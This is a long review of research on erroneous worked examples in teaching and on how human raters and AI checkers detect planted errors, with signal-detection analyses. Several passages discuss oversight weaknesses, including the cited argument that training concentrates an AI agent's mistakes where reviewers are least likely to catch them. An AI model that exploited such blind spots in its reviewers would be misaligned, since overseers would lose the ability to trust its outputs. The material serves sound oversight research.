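# Training People and AI Models to Catch Errors in Worked Reasoning

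## Planted errors and how detection is measured

A worked example is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. An erroneous example is a worked example with one or more deliberate mistakes, which the learner has to find, explain or fix. Psychologists have studied worked examples since the 1980s but have studied erroneous ones less. AI researchers now do much the same thing when they put mistakes into solutions, programs or arguments to see whether a person or a model that checks AI output catches them. Some also train the checker on this material. Whether such practice makes people or models better at catching subtly wrong reasoning depends on how researchers define and score "catching".

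A jug contains 2/5 of a litre of juice, and a glass holds 3/7 of a litre. How many glasses does the juice fill?

1. Divide the amount of juice by the size of the glass: 2/5 ÷ 3/7.
2. To divide fractions, turn one of them over and multiply: 5/2 × 3/7.
3. Multiply the tops and the bottoms: 15/14.
4. The juice fills 15/14 glasses, a little more than one.

A reader can notice that something is wrong here without following the steps. Two fifths of a litre is 0.40 and three sevenths is about 0.43, so the juice cannot fill even one glass. The reader still has to locate the error, which is in step 2, and explaining it is harder still. One litre fills 7/3 glasses, so 2/5 of a litre fills 2/5 × 7/3 = 14/15 of a glass. This is why the rule is to invert the second fraction. Step 2 inverts the first instead, which gives the number of jugs of juice needed to fill one glass.

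Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting Misconceptions*, list this inversion among the common errors in fraction arithmetic and mark it as specific to adults. They also point out that the exercise places a heavy load on working memory, because the student has to keep the correct steps in mind while identifying the wrong one, explaining why it is wrong and correcting it.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, correcting

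A checker can be good at one of these four tasks and poor at another. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, formally defines three of them. Detection means predicting, from a problem and a solution, whether the solution is correct. Localization means naming the first wrong step. Correction means producing a new solution that reaches the right final answer, which a model can do by solving the problem afresh, without finding the error. In Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of an older generation, recognized only 10% of its own wrong solutions as wrong, yet reached the right answer in 29% of them when Li asked it to verify and correct its work.

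An earlier experiment tested finding errors separately from correcting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave five then-current models step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and asked them to name the first mistaken step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best and was right about 53% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location of the error, the models corrected the outputs well. The scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters because a model may correct few errors simply because it fails to find them, and a high correction rate does not prove that it found them.

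Feedback is more useful when it explains an error as well as locating it. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, compared several kinds of help on 200 examples. Showing a model a flawed chain of reasoning barely improved its answers, marking the wrong step improved them modestly, and naming the type of error helped most. This suggests that when a rater flags a solution but can't say what is wrong with it, the feedback lacks its most useful part.

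### Why researchers plant errors

The mistake in step 2 above is a planted error, meaning that someone inserted it on purpose and knows where it is and what is wrong. A natural error is one that a person or model makes without being asked to. A checker will eventually face natural errors, but they are awkward to experiment with. To compute the share of errors that a checker catches, a researcher must know how many there were, including those that everyone missed.

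Tyen and colleagues used natural errors, and for four of their five tasks they had at least three people label each solution. They had chosen tasks in which mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, and the labellers agreed almost perfectly. Labelling a long proof or an unfamiliar program would take far more work, and the labellers might overlook the same errors as the raters under test.

Planting errors removes that difficulty. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) studied people checking AI reasoning in different formats. The researchers made 42 flawed versions of nine correctly solved problems and checked by hand that each contained exactly one intended error. Participants first located the error and then chose its type from five options. Only two of those types, a wrong calculation and a wrong premise, were used as intended answers. "Missing reasoning step"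 was also an option, but none of the planted errors was an omission, meaning an error of leaving out a needed step, premise or piece of information. A good score in this study would therefore not be evidence that people notice omissions.

Controlling the error also lets researchers test what a checker responds to. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), the researchers damaged the reasoning and the final answer of mathematical solutions separately. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end. An AI judge that looks only at the answer will accept this version, so a judge that rejects it must have read the steps. Another edit replaces the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it appears, which leaves a consistent argument for a false result.

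The drawback of planted errors is that they may be unlike natural ones. For instance, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes six ways of corrupting a step in a multiplication, each applied with a set probability. A model's own errors may not be of the same kinds or occur in the same proportions.

### Human raters and AI checkers

Language models learn part of their behaviour from human ratings. Commonly, a human rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This training rewards flawed answers that raters reliably prefer. Many models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the answer, and a checker may read that too.

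The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. *Cognitive Science*, the part of the fund's research agenda on human supervision, describes the problem of systematic rater error. Raters' idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can push the training signal in a consistent direction. Independent random mistakes tend to cancel out when developers pool many ratings, but a bias that most raters share remains, and the model learns it.

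AISI asks how developers can get a model whose outputs are actually good when the people rating them know less about the task than the model does. It assumes that the outputs, which may be text, code or actions, have a true quality that is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it immediately. One or more human raters express preferences about the outputs, with or without stating their confidence, and developers use these preferences to align the model. Other AI agents may assist the raters, but they are also less expert than the model. AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means arranging the rating process so that imperfect judgments still lead to a good result. Its eight example questions include ones about weighting ratings by confidence, pooling them, letting raters confer, and letting raters question the model. None is about training raters to find errors,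 which would address the same problem by improving the raters' skill.

Training against raters can also change which errors remain. Raters penalize the errors they recognize, so training makes those rarer and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones.

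*Human-AI Complementarity* observes that as AI systems take on more complex tasks, it becomes harder to verify their outputs and give good feedback. Scalable oversight is the field that looks for ways around this problem, and much of it uses AI checkers, which are models that read reasoning and look for errors. A critic writes comments. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the subject of *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), comments on computer code, and its developers could count the bugs it caught because they had bugs inserted in advance. A verifier returns a score or a verdict. A process reward model is a verifier trained to score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. A monitor watches a system in use for signs of trouble.

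### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A checker's hit rate is the share of flawed solutions that it flags as flawed. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it wrongly flags. Each rate is hard to interpret without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of someone who studies 25 faces and says "yes, I saw it" every time when shown the same 25 again. This person scores 100% but may not remember any of the faces. Classroom exercises have the same problem if every solution contains a mistake and the students know it. The students practise locating and explaining mistakes, but they never have to decide whether a solution contains one, and their teacher cannot measure their false-alarm rate.

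Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions on uncertain evidence, separates a checker's ability from its readiness to flag. In the version set out by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, each item produces some value on an internal scale. Here the scale would be how suspicious a solution seems. Flawed solutions seem more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. The checker flags everything above a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together. To gain hits while reducing false alarms, the checker has to pull the two distributions apart. Two formulas capture this:

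d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions. It is 0 for a checker that cannot tell flawed from sound and grows as the checker improves. The value c shows where the criterion lies relative to the neutral point midway between the distributions. A negative c means a lean towards flagging and a positive c a lean towards letting things pass. (Some publications leave out the minus sign, which reverses this reading.)

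Suppose a rater flags 50% of flawed solutions and 10% of sound ones before a course of error-finding practice, and 70% and 30% afterwards. Reporting only the hit rate would make the practice look successful because it would leave out the increase in sound solutions wrongly flagged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.05 |
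| Criterion c | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Correct verdicts if half the solutions are flawed | 70% | 70% |
| Correct flags if 2% of the solutions are flawed | 9.3% | 4.5% |

Before training, d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. Afterwards it is 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05. The rater has become more suspicious but no more discerning. A rater who had only lowered the criterion, with d′ still at 1.28, would have reached 70% hits with about 22% false alarms, whereas this rater has 30%. Plain accuracy on a balanced test is the same before and after, so it doesn't show the change.

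The drop in d′ may reflect a lower criterion rather than a loss of ability. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and they call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. If suspicion varied about 1.44 times as widely among flawed solutions as among sound ones, both of the rater's results would fit a single unchanged ability with a lower criterion. In this invented case, the narrower spread divided by the wider one is 0.69. Some inequality of this kind is common, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives about 0.80 as the typical ratio in human recognition memory. Graded ratings can show which explanation is right because each level of suspicion supplies another pair of rates, whereas yes-or-no judgments supply only one. Under either explanation, the training did not improve the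 rater's ability to tell flawed solutions from sound ones.

In a small experiment, a rater may catch all 20 planted errors. The hit rate is then 1, which has an infinite z-score, so d′ cannot be calculated. One standard correction adds half a hit and one trial, giving 20.5 out of 21, and does the same for false alarms. The resulting d′ is usable, but when performance is nearly perfect, its value depends partly on the correction.

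Real checkers do change their criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, half of which violated one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied the account of the checking supposedly done, from no account to a detailed walk through every requirement. When the reviews offered as evidence did not name the restaurant they described, the detailed account raised false alarms from 39% to 60% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 70%. However, d′ did not fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it), while c moved from −0.94 to −1.59, meaning that the models rejected recommendations on less evidence of a fault. The hit rate was at least 99% throughout because the models always had a review exposing the violation, so the experiment is a poor guide to subtle errors. Its count of "right-reason hits", rejections that named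 the requirement actually violated, is worth copying. These made up 98% of all hits.

### When flawed solutions are rare

Experiments often make half the items flawed, which is efficient for estimating both rates, but the proportion is far lower in many real settings. AISI expects that a human auditor reviewing an AI system's activity may find nearly all of it fine, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Inspectors in other fields are known to miss rare targets, and rarity causes problems even when attention doesn't lapse.

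Suppose the invented rater checks 1,000 solutions, of which 20 are flawed. Before training, the rater catches 10 of the 20 and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 sound ones, so about 9% of the 108 flags are correct. After training, the rater catches 14 and wrongly flags 294, and the share of correct flags drops to about 4.5%. Anyone following up the flags then has to check about 22 for each real error, up from about 11.

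Whether the training is still worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do. The training leads to four more caught errors and 196 more false alarms, or 49 false alarms for each additional error caught. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, finding one more error takes about eight hours of extra work. That is worthwhile for a flaw in a drug-dosing program, but not for a slip in a homework answer.

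## How students learn from flawed worked examples

A worksheet for an algebra class shows how an invented student, Himanshu, tried to solve x² + 8x − 48 = 0 by factoring. He chose 24 and −2 as factors of −48. Students read that these factors are wrong and explain in writing why he can't use them. The two numbers multiply to −48, but they add up to 22, and they have to add up to 8, the number in front of x. The correct pair is 12 and −4, which gives x = −12 or x = 4. Each student then solves a similar equation alone.

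The worksheet comes from a classroom experiment by Barbieri and Booth (2020). In *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, Barbieri and Silla (2023) later examined the students' written work to find out why the exercise had helped.

### The steps of the exercise

In the full exercise, the student reads a flawed solution, finds the error, explains it, corrects it and gets feedback. Many experiments omit some of these steps.

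Finding the error can be slow. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* gives the example of a long subtraction in which the solver forgot to carry a one, where the learner has to track every step to see what went wrong. Himanshu's worksheet points to the factors, so students don't have to do this. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Learning from errors?*, 2022) ran a trial in a medical statistics course in which they told students that each solution was incorrect but left them to work out the mistake.

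Explanations can be free or guided. Barbieri and Booth's students wrote theirs in their own words, while Wang and colleagues' students chose from several options. Some exercises then require students to correct the solution, and others, like Himanshu's, move straight to a new problem. Feedback ranges from none to a full explanation of why the step was wrong. Barbieri and Booth's students could ask their teacher questions but got no systematic feedback.

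### Why a wrong solution might teach something

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why flawed worked examples help students learn. One is that they make misconceptions explicit, so students can see why they are wrong. Misconceptions are firmly held beliefs that are wrong or only partly right, often because the learner has applied a sound rule to cases where it doesn't hold. One misconception Barbieri and Booth targeted is that a parabola's axis of symmetry lies at the y-value of its turning point, when it lies at the x-value.

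Students may also gain negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what does not work. The psychologist Robert Siegler theorized that people know several strategies for a type of problem at once, and that these strategies compete each time people meet such a problem. A student who has explained why one strategy fails should be less tempted to use it and more confident in the correct one. In a field experiment cited by Barbieri and Silla, Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) found that sixth-graders gained more negative knowledge of fractions from incorrect examples than from correct ones.

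Showing a correct solution alongside the wrong one may also help, because the contrast draws attention to the step that matters. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) tried this with decimals and suggested that students learned to tell right procedures from wrong ones. Students who saw both kinds of examples also wrote more about correct concepts than students who saw only correct ones. Such comparisons are harder for students who know little about the topic.

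Students may learn partly from the act of explaining. To explain why a step is wrong, a student has to identify the rule or principle it breaks, whereas students can easily read past a correct step without thinking. Wang and colleagues suspect that complete, correct solutions give students an illusion of understanding. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes a more general account, cascade theory, which treats learning as a series of impasses, reflections and repairs. A flawed example is more likely than a correct one to get a learner stuck, and a learner who gets stuck has to think about why.

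### Testing two of the explanations

Barbieri and Booth studied 206 students in eleven algebra classes at one middle school in the American Midwest. They randomly assigned students within each class to one of four groups. One group only solved problems, completing 24 over four lessons. The other three groups each studied 12 examples and solved 12 problems. The first of these saw correct examples and explained why a step was right. The second saw examples containing a student's error and explained the error. The third saw correct examples but explained why a particular mistake, which the worksheet mentioned but did not show, would have been wrong.

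The table shows the students' work during the lessons. The last two rows show how much higher each example group scored than the problem-solving group on the final tests, after adjustment for earlier scores.

| | Problem solving only | Correct example | Correct example, possible error | Displayed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems solved correctly | 33% | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Targeted errors made, of those possible | 12.3% | 7.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
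| Explanations about procedure | – | 33% | 33% | 42% |
| Explanations about concepts | – | 26% | 15% | 23% |
| Lead on algebra concepts (percentage points) | – | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Lead on equation solving (percentage points) | – | 2.9 | 6.6 | 12.1 |

All three kinds of example improved conceptual understanding by about the same amount. On equation solving, only the displayed-error group did reliably better than the problem-solving group. It did not do reliably better than the other two example groups, so the experiment is weaker evidence that incorrect examples work better than correct ones than the last row suggests.

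Barbieri and Silla then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect occurs through an intermediate variable. They multiplied the effect of the examples on the intermediate variable by the relation between that variable and the final score. For misconceptions, the intermediate variable was the share of targeted errors that students made on the practice problems. Correct examples lowered this share by 0.24 on a standardized scale, and each one-unit increase in the share was associated with a final concept score 0.54 lower, so the indirect effect was 0.24 × 0.54, or 0.13. The indirect effects of the other two kinds of example were also statistically significant.

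In their discussion, Barbieri and Silla credit displayed errors with the largest reduction in misconceptions, but in their averages the displayed-error group made the most targeted errors of the three example groups. The indirect effect they report for displayed errors, 0.10, matches the product of 0.54 and 0.19, and 0.19 is the coefficient they list for the possible-error group. The two groups' coefficients therefore seem to be swapped in the paper. If so, seeing a displayed error reduced that error slightly less than seeing a correct solution did. Fewer misconceptions would then help explain why studying examples works better than practice alone, but not why incorrect examples would work better than correct ones. Students who studied displayed errors still made fewer of them than students who had only solved problems, which addresses teachers' common worry that students will copy the errors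 they study.

The evidence on explanations is thinner. The displayed-error group wrote more explanations about procedure, and students who wrote more of them solved equations better. The indirect effect was small (0.06) and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). Barbieri and Silla describe these as explanations of the principles underlying procedures, but their sample coding classifies an answer as procedural if it describes a step without the reason behind it, and as conceptual if it gives the reason. Conceptual explanations did not predict equation solving. The data tentatively support the claim that errors draw attention to the steps of a method, but not that they lead students to understand its principles.

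In both analyses, the researchers assigned the examples at random but could not control how many errors a student made or what kind of explanation a student wrote. More able students may simply have made fewer errors, written clearer explanations and scored higher on the final test, and adjusting for earlier test scores accounts for only part of this difference in ability. About a quarter of the final tests were also missing.

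### How large the benefit is

The broadest estimate comes from *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025), which pooled 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem solving. Erroneous examples had a small but real average advantage of g = 0.136. Like the similar statistic d, g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. (This d is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′.) If scores follow a normal curve, an advantage of this size moves a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 55th percentile.

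An earlier meta-analysis seems to contradict Alemdag and colleagues. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effects from 55 studies and found an average benefit of g = 0.48 for worked examples. Effects were larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones, whereas Alemdag and colleagues found a benefit for erroneous examples. Effects were also smaller when students were prompted to explain the examples, but Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when students had to explain the error or received an explanation.

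The effect sizes differ mostly because the researchers compared different things. The 0.48 measures the benefit of having examples rather than none. Alemdag and colleagues' average includes comparisons with correct examples, which already provide most of that benefit. As a made-up illustration, if erroneous examples were 0.4 better than problem solving and 0.1 worse than correct examples, a pool split evenly between the two comparisons would average 0.15, close to the published figure. Both results can therefore hold even if correct examples are better overall. Whether they are better is uncertain, because that ranking relies on differences between studies, which may also have differed in their pupils, topics and tests.

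The two meta-analyses may conflict on prompts because they cover different material. A correct example already contains what the student needs, so asking the student to explain it may mainly take time and effort. An erroneous example without any explanation can leave the student with a wrong step and no idea why it is wrong. Neither meta-analysis tests this account directly, and both compare studies that happened to use prompts with studies that didn't.

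Experiments that varied self-explanation give mixed results. Heitzmann ran three studies with erroneous examples in teacher training, nursing and medicine. Prompts to self-explain harmed learning in teaching and nursing, but not in medicine. She suggests that prompts may hinder learning when learners have less scientific knowledge to draw on.

Wang and colleagues trained students to explain errors rather than only prompting them to do so. All 91 medical students in the study worked through erroneous examples once a week for ten weeks. For 47 of them, the instructor first demonstrated how to explain an error by thinking aloud. The other 44 saw an ordinary worked example on the blackboard instead. The trained group averaged 78.0 on the mid-term exam, against 74.3 for the other group, and 77.5 against 72.5 on the final exam, which took place after the exercises had stopped. Both differences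 exceed one standard deviation, which is very large for a change in classroom exercises, so the result needs replication before similar gains can be expected elsewhere. The trial supports teaching people how to explain errors, but it can't show that errors teach more than correct examples, because every student worked with errors.

### A benefit that appeared a week later

The best-known positive results come from a web-based tutor for decimals. Isotani, Adams and colleagues tested an early version in *Can Erroneous Examples Help Middle-School Students Learn Decimals?* (2011), giving 255 pupils erroneous examples, correct worked examples or problems to solve with support. In this version, though, the erroneous examples worked no better than the alternatives.

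Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014), in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, tested 208 middle-school pupils. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, which were all based on common misconceptions. The other group solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups did not differ significantly on an immediate test. A week later, the erroneous-example group scored higher by d = 0.62, which puts its average pupil at about the 73rd percentile of the other group. *Learning Math from Errors*, a commentary by psychologists at The Learning Scientists, notes that the benefit held for pupils of different ability levels.

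McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015), in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, repeated the experiment with 390 pupils. This time the comparison pupils solved problems and explained their solutions, and the program gave both groups feedback on whether their work was correct. Again there was no difference between the groups at first, and the pupils who had studied erroneous examples did better a week later, but by a smaller margin than before.

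| | Adams and colleagues | McLaren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 208 | 390 |
| Immediate test | no significant difference | no difference |
| Test one week later | d = 0.62 | d = 0.33 |
| Preferred lesson | problem solving | problem solving |

The replication had nearly twice as many pupils, so it gives a better estimate of the size of the effect. Both groups in the replication had to explain and got feedback, so neither explaining nor feedback alone can account for the difference. McLaren and colleagues relate the difference to "desirable difficulty", the finding in memory research that harder practice can produce longer-lasting learning.

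A much smaller trial found the reverse. In *Effects of Erroneous Examples*, Melis and Kriesell gave a German class of 25 seventh-graders a percentage problem. Half the class had to solve it, and the other half had to correct a flawed solution to it. The pupils who corrected the error scored 68% on the immediate test, against 42% for the others, but both groups scored about 64% on the delayed test. The trial used only one example in one class, so it can't outweigh the larger trial of nearly 600 pupils. The researchers also point out that the error was arbitrary rather than a typical misconception. Still, the result suggests that correcting one flawed solution is not enough for a lasting effect.

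Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, used log files from a decimal-tutor experiment to check whether the most confused pupils learned the most, as they might if difficulty is what makes the exercise work. They built software that inferred from a pupil's step-by-step actions when the pupil was confused or frustrated. As expected, pupils given erroneous examples were confused and frustrated more of the time. But in both groups, more confusion and frustration went with lower scores on the immediate and delayed tests, though the link was weaker among pupils who studied errors. Richey and colleagues conclude that these pupils learned more despite the confusion, not because of it.

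The correlation between confusion and low test scores is some evidence against the idea that getting stuck drives learning, but does not refute it. Pupils who understand little are often confused and also do badly on tests, so the correlation would appear even if an occasional impasse helped. It is safer to conclude that teachers should not assume an exercise is working because pupils are confused, or failing because they complain.

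### Learners who cannot find the error

Novices often can't explain a mistake because they don't know where it is. Große and Renkl (2007), in *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples*, gave university students probability problems with either correct solutions only or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Students who already knew a fair amount did better on unfamiliar problems after the mixture, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. Marking the errors for some of the students who got the mixture helped the weaker ones but not the stronger ones.

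Research on algebra appears to show the opposite. Barbieri and Silla cite an earlier study by Barbieri and Booth (2016) in which incorrect examples were particularly helpful to students with low prior knowledge. This may be because students in the algebra exercises that Barbieri and Silla describe are shown the mistake and only have to explain it. Große and Renkl's weaker students did badly when they had to find the mistake and better when someone marked it. If so, prior knowledge matters mainly for finding an error, and a novice who is shown the error can learn from it. The decimal tutor also gave students help, which may explain why its benefit did not depend on ability. Tsovaltzi and colleagues (2009) built help into their exercises because, they argued, students are not used to erroneous examples and need support with them.

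A programming experiment fits this view well. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students worked examples of code with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language, as a missing bracket does. A semantic error lies in the logic or content of code that may look well formed. The novices found and corrected syntactic errors fairly accurately, and those who did so learned more. They rarely found the semantic errors, which had no effect on their learning.

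This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to train people to catch subtle mistakes, since semantic errors are the subtle kind. But the students were beginners, and the experiment leaves open whether they would have learned from the semantic errors if someone had pointed them out. It does show that beginners don't benefit just from being exposed to mistakes they can't see.

Students can miss an error even in a familiar topic if the solution uses an unfamiliar method. Melis and Kriesell observed that their untrained pupils looked for errors by comparing the example with their own method, step by step. When the flawed solution used a different method, the pupils were unlikely to find the error without help. This observation comes from one class and was not quantified, but it describes a plausible limit on checking by comparison.

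Students with prior knowledge do not always benefit from erroneous examples either. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues had undergraduates practise fraction arithmetic with a tutoring program that offered either problems alone or problems and erroneous examples. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them. Because a non-significant result often means only that a study was too small to detect a difference, the researchers also compared how well the data fitted models with and without an advantage for erroneous examples. The data favoured the model without one. The study measured change from a pre-test to a post-test, so it would have missed a benefit that emerged only a week later, as one did with decimals.

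Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer's 2025 review of 40 studies also finds that results vary with the learner and the help they receive. *Wrong answers, right learning*, the University of Maine at Presque Isle's summary of the review for teachers, reports that erroneous examples can improve learning, but that the benefit depends strongly on prompts, feedback, task complexity and prior knowledge.

### Feedback in medical training

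Kopp, Stark and Fischer (2008), in *Fostering diagnostic knowledge through computer-supported, case-based worked examples*, assigned 153 medical students to worked cases with or without errors. Half of the students in each condition received elaborated feedback, and the rest received only the correct result. Students who studied cases with errors and received elaborated feedback gained the most diagnostic knowledge. Differences in study time or prior knowledge did not explain this.

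The group repeated the design with 124 students, using thyroid disease in place of high blood pressure. Combining errors with elaborated feedback again worked best, while errors with feedback that gave only the correct result impaired learning. Students who are told only the right diagnosis may not be able to work out which step failed in a long chain of reasoning.

Kopp, Stark and colleagues (2009) compared erroneous with correct examples in a third experiment, with 61 students, reported in *Self-Regulated Learning with Case-Based Worked Examples*. Students given erroneous examples scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also reported a heavier mental load and felt they had learned less. With about 30 students per group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

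### Solving problems and detecting errors

Most of these experiments measured whether students could solve problems or answer questions about a topic after the exercise. Barbieri and Booth tested algebra, Wang and colleagues used course exams, and Kopp and colleagues tested diagnostic knowledge. Alemdag and colleagues' average of 0.136 is for learning in general. None of these figures is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Students who learn to solve fraction problems probably also get better at checking them, but that is an inference, and their checking could improve by a quite different amount than their problem solving.

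The decimal researchers planned to measure error detection by showing pupils worked examples before and after the lessons and asking whether each was correct, according to the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The advantages of 0.62 and 0.33 are for the delayed tests as a whole and do not isolate this skill. Adams and colleagues report something close to it. Pupils who had studied errors judged more accurately whether their own test answers, which contained natural errors, were correct (d = 0.49). This result may partly reflect better decimal skills, because a pupil who thinks every answer is right will also look more accurate as the number of right answers goes up.

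Beege and colleagues also measured error detection, but as something that happened during the lesson and helped explain what students learned. They did not aim to improve detection.

In *Watching people fail*, a doctoral thesis on medical education, Strobel (2016) showed advanced medical students three videos in which an actor playing a fellow student diagnosed a patient who was short of breath. In the correct version, the student in the video considered several explanations and reached the right one. In the erroneous version, the same student took the same history but gave weight to the wrong symptoms and didn't follow up the alternatives. Half of the viewers of each version also had to write feedback for the student in the video on what was good, what was bad and where the error was. A separate group read a textbook chapter instead. Usable data came from 121 students.

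Afterwards, Strobel gave everyone two written cases with 15 reasoning errors across 28 places where one could occur. Students who had watched the erroneous videos detected errors better than students who had watched the correct ones. This is direct evidence that studying other people's mistakes can improve error detection, at least within the same session and on the same medical complaint.

The study has two limitations as a test of checking. First, the detection test was not very reliable (its internal consistency was 0.61, where 1 would mean that all its items measured exactly the same thing). Second, both written cases contained errors, so students never had to judge whether a case was sound as a whole. Students could raise false alarms at the 13 places without an error, but Strobel expressed detection as a single percentage. Without separate rates for hits and false alarms, it is hard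 to tell whether students had become better at telling errors from correct work or just more suspicious after seeing a fellow student fail.

Writing feedback made students worse at both error detection and diagnostic knowledge, although Strobel had expected it to help. Earlier research he cites suggests this may be because people learn from writing feedback when it is detailed and gives reasons, but can learn less when it is shallow. In his second experiment, students who spoke their feedback went into more detail than those who wrote it, and students who gave more detail tended to learn more. Adding an expert's feedback to the erroneous videos made no difference, contrary to the results of Kopp and colleagues.

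## Whether practice at finding errors transfers to new problems

In Strobel's study, medical students looked for errors in cases about the same complaint they had just watched a fellow student diagnose. People who check AI output will mostly face problems and mistakes that no exercise covered, so practice helps them only if it transfers, meaning that it improves their performance on new problems or error types.

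### Three kinds of transfer

Suppose a course teaches people to catch the mistake in the juice problem, where the solver inverted the wrong fraction. A trainee who later catches the same inversion in a problem about petrol shows same-error transfer. A trainee who notices that a solver added two fractions by adding their denominators, a mistake the course never mentioned, shows new-error transfer. Cross-subject transfer occurs if the course also makes trainees better at finding faults in computer programs or legal arguments.

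Educational psychologists more often use the terms near and far transfer. *Enhancing students’ critical thinking skills* (van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2021) uses near transfer to mean applying a skill in a very similar situation, such as an exam with the kind of problem practised in class, and far transfer to mean applying it in situations that share an underlying structure but look unfamiliar. These terms describe how different two situations are, not whether the error is new, so a finding of far transfer may have little to do with catching errors.

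Raters most need their practice to transfer to new kinds of errors. Training a model on human ratings leaves in place the errors that raters miss, so a rater who can catch only practised errors becomes less useful as the model improves. Transfer across subjects matters to someone who rates both medical and legal answers, but a programmer who reviews only code doesn't need it.

Wong (2023), in *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, says that transfer requires learners to recognize that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it, and apply it correctly. Recognition is a large part of a checker's job, because a flawed solution is not labeled with the lesson that applies. Experiments that tell participants which idea to use do not test recognition.

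### Reasoning tasks that students had not practised

Van Peppen and colleagues tested whether studying errors in reasoning helps people avoid errors they have not practised on. Their 170 participants were first-year students in a compulsory critical-thinking course at a Dutch university of applied sciences. All watched a 12-minute video with two correct worked examples and then did four practice tasks. One group compared a correct solution with an erroneous one and said which was wrong and where. Another explained why correct solutions were right. A third saw only erroneous solutions and had to find the wrong step and supply the right answer. The last group solved the problems themselves.

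The practice tasks were syllogism questions and conjunction questions. In a syllogism question, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. If everything you can smoke is healthy, and you can smoke cigarettes, it follows that cigarettes are healthy. Most people call this argument invalid because they know the conclusion is false. Conjunction questions test whether people apply the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. People often break this rule when the two things seem connected, as old age and heart attacks do.

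The later tests added two types of task that nobody had practised. Wason selection tasks test whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong or only for evidence that fits it. Base-rate tasks test whether people consider general statistics when they judge a single case. Students could solve the Wason tasks with the logic behind syllogisms and the base-rate tasks with basic statistics, so success would have counted as new-error transfer within a subject.

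| Average score | Practised tasks | Unpractised tasks, as published | Unpractised tasks, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 27% | not tested | not tested |
| Immediately after | 50% | 18% | 27% |
| Three weeks later | 56% | 20% | 30% |
| Nine months later | 63% | 25% | 37% |

The last column corrects an apparent error in the published percentages. The researchers left two of the six unpractised questions out of the scoring because very low scores on them made the measure less reliable. But the published percentages match the scores on the individual questions only if the total for the remaining four is divided by six instead of four. The correction raises every group's score by half and doesn't change how the groups compare.

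The type of practice made no reliable difference on either set of tasks. Immediately after practice, students who had looked for errors scored 47% on the practised tasks and students who had solved problems scored 57%, but this gap was not statistically significant. The experiment was almost certain to detect a medium-sized advantage for one method but had only about a 40% chance of detecting a small one, and Alemdag and colleagues found a small average benefit for erroneous examples.

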